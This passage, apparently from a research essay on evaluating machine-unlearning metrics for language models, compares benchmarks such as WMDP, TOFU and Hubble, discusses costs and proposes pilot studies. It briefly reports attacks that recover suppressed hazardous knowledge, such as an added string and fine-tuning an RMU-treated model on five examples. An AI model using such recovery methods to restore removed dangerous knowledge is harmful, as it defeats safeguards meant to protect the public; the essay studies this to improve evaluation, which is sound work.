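Conclusions changed with the format, which supports the second principle. The attack with the added string reached 53.9% on WMDP when the model chose a letter but 26.3% when it wrote the answer. In another comparison, NPO made it slightly harder to get the model to choose the right letter but tended to make it easier to get it to write the right answer. Feng and colleagues want evaluators to report results for every format. They also suggest checking how short a prompt can be and still make the model reproduce a text. If a prompt much shorter than the text is enough, the model has memorised the text and the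 unlearning has failed, but failing to find such a prompt is inconclusive.

### Cheaper alternatives

A team may not need a general result if it can validate a metric for its own use, which fits the view that validity belongs to an interpretation. This suits a company that has fine-tuned a public model on private records, because it can train some copies without certain records and test the metric on the kind of data it cares about. But it needs enough copies. With five models of each kind, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.15, and personnel psychologists spent decades misreading local studies that were too small. For virology or Stephen King, local validation requires the same missing retain models as the full design.

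A synthetic benchmark such as TOFU can serve as a necessary test only if anything that works on the target benchmark would also work on TOFU. Failure on TOFU would then rule out a metric or method, though success may prove little. Suppose instead that 80% of the metrics that work on WMDP would pass on TOFU, along with 40% of those that do not, and that a team gives a new metric an even chance of working on WMDP. Neither result would then be decisive, but failure on TOFU should lower that chance to 25%, and success should raise it to 67%.

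Unlearning methods provide a test of this view. RMU, which Li and colleagues developed for WMDP, did badly on TOFU in Block and colleagues' experiments, where it destroyed the model's ability to answer other questions. Yet on WMDP it can greatly lower accuracy with little effect on general exams. Anyone who wanted that result would have been wrong to reject RMU because of TOFU. TOFU requires a method to separate some authors from others described in almost the same way, whereas WMDP requires it to separate a field from nearly everything else.

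RMU's failure on TOFU was a better guide to its performance on *Hubble* than on WMDP. *Hubble* also requires a method to erase some biographies and keep others like them, and RMU damaged the ones it was supposed to keep, as did the two other methods that Wei and colleagues tried. On WMDP, RMU's more serious weakness is that the суppressed knowledge is easy to recover, which damage to neighbouring facts would not have predicted. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set raised an RMU-treated model's accuracy from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. A failure on a synthetic benchmark therefore counts against a method on another task to the extent that the other task makes the demand that caused the failure. The same applies to metrics. A metric that cannot detect suppression in TOFU's simple facts deserves suspicion everywhere,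 but one that fails because TOFU's answers are whole sentences may work well on single words.

Cost is the most practical objection. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which comes to 2.3 × 10²² operations for one of O'Brien and colleagues' models. If a rented chip performs 400 trillion operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, each model costs about $40,000, and training ten with the knowledge and ten without it would cost about $800,000. Few university groups could pay that for one subject and one model size. For comparison, *Hubble* took 200,000 hours of processor time.

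Sharing training runs can considerably reduce the computation needed. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, carried out ten experiments in a single pretraining run, on models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. They changed only 1.8% of the training data, reproduced the results of five earlier studies, and found negligible interactions between the experiments. Two of the ten inserted invented facts and the news articles from MUSE. An algorithm adjusted how often each invented fact appeared to keep the model's knowledge near a chosen level, which could help test a metric's scale. The model still answered only 25% of the questions about these facts correctly, so a meta-evaluation would need to show them to the model more often. If two such runs contained complementary sets of facts, each model would be a retain model for the other's facts.

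A team can also start with a pilot study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends varying the factors that will vary in actual use, to find out where most of the variation lies before running a larger study. A pilot for unlearning metrics would need no new pretraining, because O'Brien and colleagues and Wei and colleagues have released their models. A team could run the twelve metrics from the TOFU studies on both sets of models, adapting the metrics that require a known answer, and see which still separate the models that learned the material from those that did not.
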